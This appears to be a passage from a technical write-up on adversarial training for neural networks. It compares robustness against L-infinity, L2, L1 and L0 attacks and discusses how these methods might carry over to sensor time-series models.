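| Training | Clean | L-infinity attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Most harmful of three | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Combined search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

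Compared with L-infinity training alone, the combined search lowered accuracy against L-infinity attacks by less than three points and more than tripled accuracy against L1 attacks. A network for ordinary images can evidently have useful robustness to both kinds of attack, although Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to different norms can conflict. An engineer who expects both small errors everywhere and occasional large ones could try the same approach.

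L1 training alone was the worst defence against L1 attacks. It protected reasonably well against the PGD search used in training, but failed against attacks that don't use gradients. L2 training gave almost six times the accuracy of L1 training, even though it isn't designed for sparse changes. The cause may be a weak search during training, as with one-step L0 training.

Training against several norms takes more computation and tuning. Running three separate searches takes about three times as long as running one. When Maini and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits using the most harmful of three perturbations, only 10% of the settings they tried gave more than 40% accuracy against all attacks. With the combined search, about 40% of settings gave more than 50% accuracy.

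### The cost of searching for a few pixels

The strongest L0 adversarial training methods that Zhong and colleagues compare use 20 search steps before each weight update. Each step takes about as much computation as the update, so training takes roughly ten times as long as with one step.

The choice of loss matters about as much as the number of search steps. Against strong attacks on 20 pixels, a loss that balances clean and damaged images raised accuracy from 0% to 31.0% with one search step and from 36.2% to 61.7% with 20 steps.

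Oddly, the network with 0% accuracy classified more images correctly after the one-step attack (90.4%) than when they were clean (77.5%). It had probably learned to use the changed pixels as a clue to the class. Making the same changes smaller never reduced accuracy below 69%, which suggests that the search was choosing the wrong pixels. Training on 120 pixels instead of 20 did not help against strong attacks and lowered clean accuracy to 32.5%. Random starting points, which prevent similar failures under other norms, did not help either.

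An engineer can easily check for this symptom. If a sequence model is more accurate on attacked windows than on clean ones, it is probably exploiting the attack.

### From images to sequences

The instability of L0 training should be less of a problem for bursts because they have few possible positions. A ten-step burst across all sensors has only 91 possible positions in a 100-step window, while the grey-rectangle search for faces tried about 1,900 per image. A program could therefore test a gap filled with average readings at every position, then use PGD to find the worst values at the most harmful position.

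Position matters differently in a sequence than in an image because time has a direction. A face or a traffic sign can appear in many parts of an image, so random patches soon cover whatever the network relies on. A forecasting model often relies most on the latest readings, but only one of the 91 burst positions includes the last step. Training should probably place random bursts near the end of the window more often than elsewhere.

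A patch on one photograph has no effect on the next, but a recurrent model that keeps its internal state between windows can still be wrong after the sensor has recovered. If a running value keeps 90% of its old level at each step, about 35% of the error remains ten steps after a burst ends. Training on separate windows, each with a fresh state, never exposes the model to this lingering error, so the training sequences need to continue past the end of the fault.

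None of these image experiments closely matches sensor drift. Fog and reduced contrast also change the whole input, but the image still shows the same object, such as a stop sign. A drifting thermometer gives wrong readings, and a model that estimates temperature needs other sensors to detect the error.
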